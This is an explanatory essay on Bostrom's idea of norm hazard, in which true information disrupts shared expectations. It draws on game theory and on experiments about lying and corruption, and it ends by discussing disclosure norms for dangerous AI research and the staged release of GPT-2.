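# Norm hazard: how true information can weaken good social norms

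## Bostrom's definition and its three subtypes

A norm hazard is the risk that information harmfully disrupts the shared expectations that sustain a social norm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed it among many ways knowledge can do harm in *Information Hazards* (2011). The norms concerned include traffic rules, honest dealing and the use of money.

A norm hazard is a kind of information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Bostrom leaves out falsehoods because the ways they can hurt people are obvious, as with a false claim about a drug. He also leaves out statements that do harm as acts rather than through the information they convey, such as a dictator's order to invade. Since a hazard is a risk, the harm may never happen. The research group Convergence Analysis gives the example, in its guide to the concept, of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology that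 later turns out to be safe. The group also corrects the common mistake of using the term only for information that hurts the person who learns it. Norm hazards don't fit that usage, because when a norm fails, it fails for everyone who relied on it, including people who never heard the information that made it fail.

Bostrom sorts information hazards in two ways. The first is by how the information is conveyed: as specific data (such as the genome of a lethal virus), as a general idea, as attention drawn to something already public, as a template for imitation, as a signal about the speaker, or through a vivid presentation that stirs feelings a dry one would not. The second is by effect, and it places norm hazard under "risks to social organization and markets". A neighbouring group, adversarial risks, covers cases in which a rival or an enemy gains from what he learns, as a burglar does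 when he finds out when a family is away. Damage to a norm, by contrast, can leave every member of a group worse off without benefiting any outsider.

Bostrom does not try to establish how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. In many cases, he writes, the best response is to proceed as though the hazard did not exist. Calling a true statement a norm hazard therefore identifies a possible harm without settling whether to make the statement.

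### How expectations hold a norm in place

On Bostrom's definition, some norms depend on "a coordination of beliefs or expectations among many subjects", and the hazard comes from "information that could disrupt these expectations for the worse". The definition draws on the idea of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently, given what the others do.

Driving is the simplest case. If everyone else keeps to the right, a driver who keeps to the left will crash, so each driver has his own reason to keep right, even without a law. Keeping left would work just as well if everybody did it, so each driver's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces this point to David Hume, who held in 1740 that mutually beneficial conventions would disappear if people did not know what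 behaviour to expect from one another.

Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but with corruption, one equilibrium is much better than the other. Bostrom observes that in a society with little corruption, people may do best by being honest and playing by the official rules, while in a very corrupt one the same conduct makes them suckers. For example, if officials handle building permits in order, a bribe costs money and risks prosecution. If all the other applicants pay bribes, an honest applicant's file stays at the bottom of the pile. Even if nearly everyone would prefer the honest society, no one person can create it by refusing to pay. Information can shift a society from one equilibrium to the other by changing expectations, since people who learn that bribery is more widespread than they had thought have a new reason to pay. Bostrom's norm hazard is the possibility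 of such a shift to a worse equilibrium. A true report that moved a corrupt society towards honesty would work through the same mechanism but would not be a hazard.

Bostrom lists three subtypes, whose standard examples come mostly from economics and game theory. Some concern markets, where "norm" must be read broadly enough to include any pattern of dealing that depends on what people expect of one another.

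### Information asymmetry hazard

An information asymmetry hazard is the risk that a market fails because one party to a deal may learn something the others do not know. Bostrom illustrates it with used cars, an example from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Someone who buys a new car cannot tell at first whether it is a "lemon" (American slang for a bad car). After driving it for a while he has a good idea, but a potential buyer does not.

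Akerlof's model shows that the damage can stop all trade, even when every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose used cars are worth between nothing and $20,000 to their owners, with all values equally common, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If the price is $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the remaining cars are worth only $5,625 on average to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price *p*, because the cars on offer are worth *p*/2 on average to their owners and 3*p*/4 to buyers, which is always less than *p*.

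Now suppose the owners know no more than the buyers. Each owner has to treat his car as an average one, worth $10,000 to him, and buyers will pay up to $15,000 for an average car. If buyers have the money, every car sells, and each sale creates $5,000 of value. Trade also survives in Akerlof's model if both sides have the same well-founded estimate of each car's value. The market fails when only the owners know how good their cars are.

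In Bostrom's medical version, genetic tests tell people a great deal about their future health, and privacy law keeps the results from insurers. People with bad results buy more cover, insurers raise premiums in anticipation, people with good results drop out, and premiums rise again. Bostrom adds that a complete collapse of the market is unrealistic, since much of the variation in health comes from other causes and from chance. Akerlof offers some evidence for the general pattern from a 1956 survey of 2,809 American families, in which hospital insurance covered 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31 per cent of those over 65. He claims only that the figures do not contradict his argument. Retirement could explain part of the drop, because the most common form of medical insurance was group cover, which generally came with a job.

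The link with norms is clearest in Akerlof's discussion of dishonesty. Sellers who pass off bad goods as good cheat their own customers, and they also drive honest sellers out of business, because buyers who expect to be cheated will not pay an honest seller's price. Akerlof counts this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty. Withholding information would not help much in such a market. Bostrom notes that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more.

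### Unveiling hazard

An unveiling hazard is the risk that a market, policy or pattern of cooperation fails once shared ignorance ends. Giving people more information does not solve this problem, because the problem comes from everyone having the information.

Insurance is again the clearest example. Suppose a hundred households each have a $200,000 house and know that one of the houses will burn down this year, but not which one. If each pays $2,000 into a pool, the pool will cover the loss. Then, before anyone signs up, a perfectly reliable forecast identifies the house. The other ninety-nine households no longer have a reason to pay, and no insurer will cover the threatened house for less than the full $200,000, so its owners face ruin instead of a $2,000 payment. This happens even though nobody was deceived and everyone has the same information.

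Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed that people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading, because early news exposes each of them to the chance of ending up on the losing side. Bostrom explains the harm somewhat differently. He argues that insurance, besides reducing uncertainty, makes the fortunate subsidize the unfortunate, and selfish people agree to this only while they do not know which group they belong to. If insurance only reduced uncertainty, information that removed the uncertainty would also remove the need for insurance, and no harm would follow.

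Hirshleifer's result has two limits. First, contracts made before the news arrives still stand. Second, public information is valuable when people can act on it. In his model of a community that can invest as well as trade, a public forecast lets everyone put resources into the project that will pay off instead of the one that will be worthless. A household that knew its old wiring would otherwise burn the house down would replace the wiring. The harm is greatest when the news arrives before people have made contracts and they can do nothing with it except withdraw from the pool.

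Bostrom applies the reasoning to politics, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a just society is the one people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in it they would occupy. Real voters are behind a partial veil, since they do not know what will happen to them or their grandchildren. Bostrom suggests that elite support for a social safety net might weaken if members of the elite could be certain that nobody in their families would ever need it. He presents this as a possible effect and does not measure it.

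His other example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. If the same players meet repeatedly and do not know when they will stop, cooperation can make sense, because a player who defects today gains 2 points now but risks losing 2 in every later round if his partner stops cooperating.

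If the players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, the argument for cooperating fails, starting with the last round. In round ten, there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded, so both defect. In round nine, both know that the other will defect in round ten whatever they do, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. They finish with 10 points each, where steady cooperation would have given them 30.

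Real players cooperate more than the backward argument predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of indeterminate length, except in the last few rounds. The argument works only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. A slight suspicion that the other player may not reason this way can make it rational to cooperate.

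Everyone can know a fact without it doing the damage to cooperation that it would do as common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The game theorist Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Players can be almost certain of the exact number, and know through many layers that the others know it, and still be able to cooperate. In the experiment reported in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one member of each pair saw the true number of rounds and the other saw a number five lower. Both knew that the game would end and that the other knew this. Theory allows either defection throughout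 or cooperation until the second-last round under these conditions, and many players did cooperate.

### Recognition hazard

A recognition hazard is the risk that a useful pretence fails once what everyone privately knows is publicly acknowledged. In Bostrom's example, two gentlemen are in a small room when one of them breaks wind. Each knows what has happened, and may also know that the other knows, but they can still avoid embarrassment. The second man acts as though he noticed nothing, and the first, after a short delay, remarks that the room seems rather overheated, which gives his companion an excuse to open the window. If either man mentioned the incident aloud, he would tell the other nothing new about what had happened, but he would end the pretence.

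A statement can have an effect even when everyone who hears it already knows its content, which is puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the effect can be traced exactly. Some people have eaten barbecued ribs, and two of them, Ann and Ben, have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face. The cook announces that at least one diner has sauce on their face, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Ann already knew this about the sauce because she could see Ben, and Ben knew it because he could see Ann. But Ann did not know that Ben knew, because her own face might have been clean, and then Ben would have seen no sauce.

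After the cook's announcement, Ann can reason that if her face were clean, Ben would see only clean faces, conclude that the cook meant him, and reach for a napkin at the first ring. When Ben does not move, she concludes that he sees a messy face, which can only be hers. Ben reasons the same way about Ann, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With three messy diners it takes three rings, and so on. The cook told them only what each had already seen, but because he said it in front of all of them, they also learned something about one another's knowledge and could work out what to do.

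The gentlemen depend on a gap of the same kind. Each may know that the other knows, but as long as nobody speaks, neither can be quite sure how much the other has understood about him, so both are free to carry on. A plain remark removes that doubt, and carrying on as before would then be an open refusal to respond to something both men have acknowledged.

Nobody can think through an endless series of thoughts about thoughts. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found that people instead track common knowledge by a shortcut, treating an event witnessed openly in each other's presence as grounds for any amount of mutual understanding. In the paper's second study, participants watched videos in which two people saw something happen, such as a coffee spill, and then heard commentators disagree about whether the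 two held beliefs about each other's beliefs nested eighteen deep. When the two had watched in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants sided with the commentator who said they did. When each had watched from hiding, 17.5 per cent sided with that commentator, although none should have. People evidently sometimes mistake private knowledge for common knowledge, which would make pretences a little more fragile than the theory implies.

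These were judgements about characters in a scene, so they are only indirect evidence of what people do. De Freitas and colleagues review earlier experiments that come closer to actual behaviour. Some participants imagined themselves as hunters deciding whether to risk a joint hunt for large game or hunt small game alone. They were more likely to choose the joint hunt after a public smoke signal than after a series of private messages. Others attributed more layers of mutual knowledge to two speakers when one of them blurted out an awkward proposition than when he strongly hinted at it. This is why tactful hints are useful, and why a blunt true sentence can do damage where a hint with the same content would not.

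### The boundaries of the concept

Money fits the definition less neatly than Bostrom suggests. He treats it as a bundle of norms, in a wide sense of the word, because people accept banknotes when they expect others to accept them. He gives counterfeiting and excessive money-printing as examples of norm hazard, since both can destroy that expectation. Yet neither plainly spreads true information. A forged note is false information, and it changes nobody's expectations while it goes undetected. Printing money is an act that can push up prices whether or not anyone reads about it. True reports of these acts do fit the definition, such as the news that many notes in circulation are forgeries, after which shopkeepers start to refuse genuine ones as well, or the news that a government is paying its bills with new money. Bostrom's definition of norm hazard does not itself contain the word "true",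 and right after the money example he remarks that false information can obviously damage norms too. The restriction to truth comes from the parent category. It seems best to keep that restriction, and to count the disclosure of forgery as a norm hazard but not the forgery itself.

Bostrom is similarly loose elsewhere in the paper. He files developments that make intellectual property easier to steal under unveiling hazard, although a trade secret is hardly a *shared* ignorance, since the firm that owns it knows it. He also suggests that even just questioning a norm, or adjusting it slightly, might weaken the authority of other norms, and that one government might use another's surveillance system to justify building its own. Neither a question nor a surveillance system is itself information, but both can carry information about what other people now regard as acceptable, and on that reading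 they fit the definition.

The concept is so broad that almost any unwelcome truth could be given the label. Convergence Analysis proposes using only the term "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. To give a specific reason in the case of a norm hazard, someone would have to identify the norm at stake, the expectation that supports it, and the worse pattern people would fall into if that expectation changed.

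Two other hazards in Bostrom's catalogue are easy to confuse with norm hazard. An ideological hazard arises when true information misleads someone by combining with his false beliefs or incomplete knowledge, as when a man who thinks he must obey a scripture learns that it tells him to drink sea water. A norm, however, can collapse among people who reason well and believe nothing false. A role model hazard is the risk that exposure to bad company corrupts a person, even when he knows the model is bad and wants to resist its influence. By contrast, someone who abandons a norm because he expects others to abandon it may still admire the norm as much as ever.

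## How true information moves a group to a worse norm

Many people keep to a norm only if they expect enough others to keep to it, so a true report about how others behave can change how its readers behave. The size and direction of the change depend on what readers believed before the report and on how many others they need to see complying.

### Conditional compliance among a hundred people

Suppose a hundred passengers ride a tram line where nobody checks tickets. Twenty always pay, forty pay if they expect at least 70 per cent of passengers to pay, and forty never pay. Nobody can see who has a ticket. Everyone believes that 80 per cent pay, so the conditional payers do too, and sixty people pay in total. Then the tram company publishes the true figure of 60 per cent. This is below the conditional payers' threshold, so they stop, and only twenty people still pay.

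The figure was true when the company published it, but it became false because the conditional payers responded by no longer paying. The company could not win them back with a later, better figure, because forty passengers never pay and the true share can never rise above 60 per cent. Payment had stayed at its old level only because people were wrong about what that level was. Honesty in a society with little corruption is more stable, because it can last even when everyone knows the facts.

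Thresholds matter as much as beliefs. If the forty conditional payers had needed only 55 per cent, the news would have disappointed them, but they would have kept paying. If ten of them had needed 65 per cent, ten 55, ten 45 and ten 35, only ten would have stopped paying after the first report. But the next ten would have stopped after a second report gave the new figure of 50 per cent, and after four reports only twenty people would still have been paying, as before. The drop after the first report would therefore have understated the full effect.

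On another line, sixty passengers always pay, thirty pay if they expect at least 50 per cent to do so, and ten never pay. Everyone believes that only 40 per cent pay, so only the sixty pay. When the company publishes the true figure of 60 per cent, the thirty join in and payment rises to ninety. Publishing the same figure cut payment to a third on the first line but raised it by half on the second. The effect of a disclosure depends on whether people think too well or too badly of each other, and on how many have a threshold between the old belief and the truth.

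One person's choice can depend on other people's for purely practical reasons. *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues, 2016) models a driver whom a police officer has stopped for a traffic offence. A bribe smaller than the fine would suit them both, but neither knows whether the other is honest. A driver who offers money to an honest officer risks a second charge, and an officer who demands money from an honest driver risks a complaint. Each therefore decides based on what he believes about the typical driver or officer. The model has two stable equilibria, universal bribery and no bribery, with a tipping point between them. At that point, a small change in beliefs sends the whole society towards one or the other. Heavier penalties make the honest outcome easier to reach, but if people are cynical enough about one another, bribery can still become general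 under strict laws.

### Information cascades

People also learn from what others do even when they don't want to fit in. In an information cascade, people copy those before them and ignore their own evidence. Bostrom lists cascades among the ways true information can damage norms. In his example, hundreds of rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival come to a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the way and has a 2/3 chance of being right. Drivers can see which way the cars ahead turn, but they don't know what the drivers of those cars remember.

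Suppose the first two cars turn right, and the third driver remembers that the way is left. He has two memories against one, so he turns right as well. The fourth driver learns nothing from this, because the third would have turned right whatever he remembered. So the fourth driver, like everyone behind him, has only the first two drivers' choices to weigh against his own memory, and he turns right too.

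Bostrom puts the chance that all the fans get lost at 1/9, the chance that the first two drivers both remember wrongly (1/3 × 1/3). The chance that a wrong cascade eventually forms is higher, because the first two may disagree and a later pair may both be wrong. If a driver whose evidence is evenly balanced follows his own memory, the first two drivers both go the correct way with probability 4/9, both go the wrong way with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. After a split, their choices cancel out and the third driver is in the same position as the first. This repeats until a pair agrees, and the chance that this pair is wrong is 1/9 divided by 5/9, or 1/5.

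In dense fog nobody could see the car ahead, and about two-thirds of the fans would find the way. Clear weather raises a typical driver's chance from 2/3 to about 4/5, but the drivers now succeed or fail together. In Bostrom's story the festival can start if enough fans arrive, and the lost ones then find it by the sound of the music. This is almost certain to happen in fog, but in clear weather there is a one in five chance that almost nobody arrives.

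A cascade may not be a norm at all. The fans turn right because they think the drivers ahead know something, and anyone with a good map would gain by leaving the queue. By contrast, a motorist in a country that drives on the right would not gain by switching to the left, however much he knew. Cascades are also easier to break than norms, since a single reliable signpost would be enough to break one. They matter for norms mainly when people treat others' behaviour as evidence of what is acceptable or what goes unpunished. A few visible violations can then persuade many people in turn that a rule no longer holds, even though most of them had private reasons to think otherwise. In that case, it would help to publish more information, specifically the private opinions that people's visible choices conceal.

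### Popitz's case for ignorance

The idea that ignorance can protect a norm is older than Bostrom's paper. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in a 1968 essay that a society which uncovered every deviation would ruin the validity of its norms. He assumed that people underestimate how often others break the rules, and he thought this mistake helped keep them from breaking the rules themselves. According to Karl-Dieter Opp's account of the thesis in *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation*, ignorance also spares a society from having to punish every violation it would otherwise discover.

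*Lifting the veil of ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015) tested the thesis with dice. Each of 466 participants threw a die in private and reported the result. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. Nobody could identify individual liars, but an excess of reported fives showed how much people lied overall. Some participants then saw the distribution of reports from an earlier experiment or from their own group of about fifteen, while a control group saw nothing. When everyone threw again, those who had seen the reports lied more than the control group.

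The effect was modest. In an early presentation of the results, Diekmann and colleagues showed average claims rising by about a quarter of a franc in the informed groups and falling by nearly as much in the control group. Almost half of the difference therefore came from people who had learned nothing. Nobody could be punished, which rules out the explanation that news of other people's cheating made punishment look less likely. Unlike in the traffic stop, a lie about a die pays the same however many others lie. The information presumably made lying seem more acceptable.

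Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, also measured what people believed beforehand. In Zurich, 240 students in groups of ten reported twelve throws in each of four paid rounds. One set of students guessed what the others in their group had reported, with a payment for accuracy, and then saw the true distribution. A second set guessed but never saw it. On average, the information increased lying slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The effect differed according to what students had believed. Among those who had underestimated the lying in their group, the estimated share of liars was 25.6 per cent with the information and 12.7 per cent without it. Among those who had overestimated it, the share was 21.8 per cent with the information and 56.3 per cent without it.

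This is the pattern of the two tram lines, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the figures. Rauhut could assign the information at random but not the beliefs, and he points out that some unmeasured trait might explain part of the result. He also reclassified students in each round, and some informed students changed groups as they learned, so the later comparisons are partly between different kinds of people. About 70 per cent of students began by underestimating the lying, which fits Popitz's assumption, but the average effect Popitz would have predicted is less certain. Rauhut also mentions a replication by Kroher and Wolbring, who again found a small increase in lying that was not statistically significant.

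Some norms get stronger when violations come to light. Opp contrasts fare-dodging with the sexual abuse of children by clergy. In both cases people had underestimated how common violations were, and punishment had been rare, yet he argues that the revelations of abuse in 2009 and 2010 strengthened the norm and led to more punishment. Hardly anyone's refusal to abuse children depends on how many others refuse. Public ignorance of the abuse had protected the offenders and harmed the victims.

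Groeber and Rauhut (2009), in *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?*, raise a different objection, which concerns the people who enforce norms. If ticket inspectors, tax auditors or doping testers think there are few hidden violations, they search less, more offenders escape, and the risk of getting caught no longer deters others. In their mathematical model, inspectors earn a reward for each violation they detect, and both the inspectors and the people they inspect must guess the number of undetected violations from the number detected. In this model, more suspicion among inspectors always reduces the true rate of violation, and more suspicion among the people they inspect reduces it in most cases.

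Groeber and Rauhut conclude that ignorance helps where members of a group enforce a norm among themselves, and does harm where paid inspectors enforce it. However, their model treats each person's moral reluctance to break the norm as fixed, so it leaves out the effect that worried Popitz, in which news of other people's violations makes a violation feel more acceptable. The model identifies an opposing effect but does not show which is stronger. It also suggests a compromise that neither side discusses, in which inspectors learn the full extent of the violations and the public does not. That would work only as long as the inspectors kept the secret.

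### Bribery and corrected beliefs in the field

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied corruption, because governments and charities spend heavily on telling the public how bad it is. Corbacho and colleagues interviewed 4,200 adults in and around San José, Costa Rica. One group saw a flyer with true survey figures, in which the share of Costa Ricans who had personally witnessed corruption rose from 16 per cent in 2006 to 24 per cent in 2011. Another group saw an equally gloomy flyer about how few people went to prison for armed assault, and a control group saw no flyer.

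Few people will admit to an interviewer that they would bribe a policeman, so Corbacho and colleagues paired that statement with a harmless one about the month in which the respondent's mother was born. Respondents said only whether exactly one of the two statements was true. The researchers knew how common such birthdays were, so they could estimate the share of willing bribers without exposing anyone. Combining these answers with direct ones, they estimated that 35 per cent of those assigned the corruption flyer would bribe an officer to avoid a ticket, compared with 27 per cent of the control group and 24 per cent of those assigned the other flyer. The eight-point gap between the corruption flyer group and the control group is uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from one point to fifteen), and it concerns what people said they would do. Still, this study is the closest of these field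 studies to a norm hazard, because a true statistic made people more willing to bribe.

In *The Curse of Good Intentions*, Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021) had 1,200 people in Lagos, Nigeria, play a game for real money. Each player and an unseen partner started with $5 each. A player could pay a $1.50 bribe to take the partner's $5 and leave with $8.50. Players who had first read that corruption was widespread were 13 percentage points more likely to pay the bribe than players who had read nothing. Among those who already thought corruption was extremely common, the difference was about 20 points. A message about religious leaders condemning corruption had a similar effect on this group. Among the other players, no message increased bribery, and one that described corruption as theft of their taxes reduced it by 15 points.

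These results fit poorly with the threshold account. Someone who already believes that nearly everyone pays bribes learns little from being told so, and should be the least likely to change his behaviour. Cheeseman and Peiffer also found that the messages did not change people's estimates of how common corruption was. They suggest that the messages worked by bringing corruption to mind, which made the pessimists act on what they already believed. If so, the Lagos experiment shows that drawing attention to a problem can do harm, but it is not evidence that new information changed anyone's expectations.

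More recent work suggests that backfiring is less general than it seemed. *Can norm-based information campaigns reduce corruption?* (Erlich and Gans-Morse, 2025) reports three experiments in Ukraine between 2017 and 2021 that compared messages about how common corruption is with messages that it is wrong. The experiments found no evidence of the backfiring that earlier studies had reported, and the moral messages had modest benefits that soon wore off. *Unraveling the Paradox of Anticorruption Messaging* (Ajzenman, Ardanaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Honduras, messages that only praised a reform of the tax agency did little or made matters worse. A message that first corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs and then described the reform did better, and in a trial with about 45,000 taxpayers it increased the tax they paid.

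*Forced to Face the Truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 400 studies of moral reminders. On average the reminders worked, with an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, but 12 per cent of the studies found significant backfiring. Messages about what people ought to do were more likely to backfire than other kinds, which fits poorly with the Ukrainian results. Many of the reminders did not correct a belief about other people, so the 12 per cent is at best a rough guide to how often a true statistic damages a norm.

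The clearest case of a true statistic improving behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of thirty from the same neighbourhood. Asked anonymously, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who were told the number, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the support.

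Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, against 6 per cent of the others. Six per cent of the informed men reported that their wives had interviewed for one, against 1 per cent of the others. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work. In a separate experiment, a survey company told some female job-seekers that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home. Of the women told this, 33 per cent chose a better-paid job outside the home over a similar one at home, against 18 per cent of the others. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underlying mistake, so it does not seem limited to the original sample.

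The Saudi men were mistaken about what others approved of, whereas Popitz was concerned with mistakes about what others do. What people do can differ from what they approve of. A government could truthfully report that most citizens pay bribes and that most of them hate doing so. The first fact might encourage people to pay bribes, while the second might discourage them.

### Who decides that a change is for the worse

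The Saudi result counts as an improvement only if one thinks that women should be free to take jobs. True information weakened a norm that had kept them at home, and a man who valued that norm could call the experiment an example of norm hazard. Popitz's followers have the same problem with their own examples. In East Germany, rooftop aerials that pointed west let everyone see how many households were watching forbidden television. Rauhut lists this as a case where visible violations eroded a prohibition, though few people now regret that it eroded. Opp limits the thesis to norms that benefit the group, as judged by its members or by some of them, which leaves open whose judgement counts when they disagree.

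Bostrom notes that people sometimes defend a policy that is bad in itself because it protects norms that block a slide into something worse. He cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who criticised such reasoning. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman examined the "jeopardy thesis", the claim that a reform, however attractive, would endanger some earlier achievement. Opponents of wider voting rights in nineteenth-century Britain warned that democracy would destroy liberty, and later opponents of the welfare state warned that it would destroy both liberty and democracy. Hirschman objected that people make this argument almost by reflex, whatever the reform. He did not think the argument was always wrong, and he also criticised reformers for reflexively assuming that every good reform strengthens the others.

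A warning about norm hazard is the jeopardy thesis applied to a disclosure instead of a reform, and it deserves the same suspicion when it comes without evidence. One reasonable test is whether the people who live under a norm would still want it if they knew the facts. Honest policing in Costa Rica would probably pass this test, and the norm against women's work failed it among the men in Riyadh. But the test is unreliable for norms that protect a minority from everyone else. Bostrom suggests that support for free speech might weaken if most people could be sure that no censor would ever silence them. A well-informed majority might then willingly give up the norm, and the people it had protected would bear the loss.

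## Publishing or withholding AI research

An AI researcher who discovers something dangerous faces two conflicting norms. The norm of open science is to publish methods and results so that others can check them and build on them. A newer norm of restraint is to withhold results that would help people do serious harm. Both norms depend on researchers expecting others to follow them. A researcher is more willing to share her code if she expects others to share theirs, and a laboratory is more willing to withhold a result if it expects its rivals not to publish the same thing a month later and take the credit. Bostrom applies the idea of norm hazard only to open science, but it applies equally well to restraint.

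### How each choice changes expectations

Suppose six laboratories independently find a cheap way to strip the safeguards from AI models. Five keep quiet and the sixth publishes. People may do harm with the method, but publication also creates a norm hazard, because the five learn that not everyone holds back. Their silence protected nobody, and the sixth laboratory got the credit. Next time some of the five will want to publish first, even if this method turned out to be harmless.

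Suppose that all six withhold the result and one of them publicly explains why. Outsiders learn that a respected laboratory can withhold a result without losing its good reputation. A laboratory that only wants to protect a product can then give the same explanation, and a researcher who has been sharing her code freely may begin to question what she gains from it.

The norms of restraint and openness also differ in how easily people can see compliance. Anyone can read a published paper, but hardly anyone knows about one that a researcher decided not to write. Breaches of restraint are therefore much easier to see than compliance, so researchers probably think their colleagues are less restrained than they are. Under open science, withholding is the breach, so researchers probably think their field is more open than it is. If so, true figures on how much researchers withhold would tend to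 strengthen restraint and weaken openness, just as the same fare-dodging figure had opposite effects on the two tram lines. This is an inference from experiments on lying and corruption, which did not involve researchers deciding what to publish.

### Bostrom's argument for free inquiry

Bostrom ends his paper with two opposed responses to the dangers of knowledge. The first is to qualify universities' professed commitment to truth and think harder about which fields to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Outsiders would help make those decisions, since scholars tend to favour their own fields. The second is to support free inquiry because it has brought great benefits and attempts to control it are dangerous.

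He does not choose between them, but he observes that norm hazard, itself an information hazard, is perhaps the strongest reason for the uncompromising position. He calls the norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting "precious yet fragile", and thinks they could be in danger if people made convenient exceptions for themselves or too readily excused the exceptions others made. Someone who accepts this argument can admit that a particular result will do more harm than good and still want it published to protect the norm.

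The argument assumes that allowing some exceptions to openness leads to more. Bostrom's own opening pages give some reason to doubt this. He lists kinds of ignorance that nearly everyone accepts, including the anonymity of patients and peer reviewers and the blinding that lets doctors measure the placebo effect. Scientists have used these practices for decades without becoming generally secretive.

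Computer security offers a closer comparison. In the 1990s many researchers published software flaws as soon as they found them, because firms often ignored private reports. The usual practice now is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the firm privately, gives it a fixed period (often 90 days) to repair the flaw, and then publishes. This exception to open publication has stayed limited because it covers one flaw, it ends on a known date, and the firm that benefits from the silence cannot extend it alone. Because someone else enforces the deadline, the exception is less convenient than the kind Bostrom warned about.

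An AI developer can copy this arrangement only if defenders have something useful to do during the delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a "defender-first window", in which chosen defenders receive a model before the public does. The window gives them an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before the public release and before a capable adversary gets an equivalent model by theft, purchase or his own work. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries succeed at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of a head start is

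μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, which means that an adversary needs a little over a year on average. Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2). A six-month window then works about 52 per cent of the time. Extending it forever raises the figure only to 68 per cent, because in the remaining cases the adversary gets there first. These rates are illustrative, but under them most of the benefit of secrecy comes early, so a deadline sacrifices less than it seems to. Restriction can even backfire if adversaries find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, because withholding a model then deprives defenders for longer than adversaries. Release may still be the worse choice, since it also equips casual wrongdoers who would never have found a substitute. But Commey examines one release at a time, which leaves out how each decision affects what the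 next developer does.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, tried to set a norm of this kind in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in plausible prose. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, but withheld the full model and its training data and code. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, impersonate others and write spam. The company called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. It said it wanted to give researchers time to discuss the risks, and hoped that other developers would also consider misuse before releasing a model.

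Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others objected that academics could not check the results or study defences without the model, while any well-funded group could build its own. Also, nobody could repair the public's readiness to believe fluent text the way a firm can patch a flaw in its software.

Two attempts to copy the model tested the proposed norm. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI. He did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he had come to believe that the field needed a habit of caution before somebody built a model that was. In August two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-sized copy, so the public got one despite Leahy's restraint. They argued that others could do the same, and that researchers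 needed such models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI, which had been releasing larger versions, published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Commey calls the GPT-2 release the standard example of using time as a policy tool, but OpenAI did not release its next large model the same way. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 through a paid service and kept the model on its own computers. This let the company watch for misuse and cut off abusers, but it also protected a product and had no end date. Outsiders could no longer tell how much of the withholding was caution and how much was business, so it was weak evidence that a rival would hold back when doing so cost money.

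### Who decides what is dangerous

Bostrom lists several responses to information hazards besides secrecy. People can do nothing, fill in partial information, tolerate the risk, or in some contexts insure against it. They can also invest less in discovering certain things. If the harm comes from distraction or bias, they can carefully choose the format and setting in which information is presented. Sometimes a policy change removes the problem. For example, universal public health care would remove the problem that genetic tests pose for private insurance.

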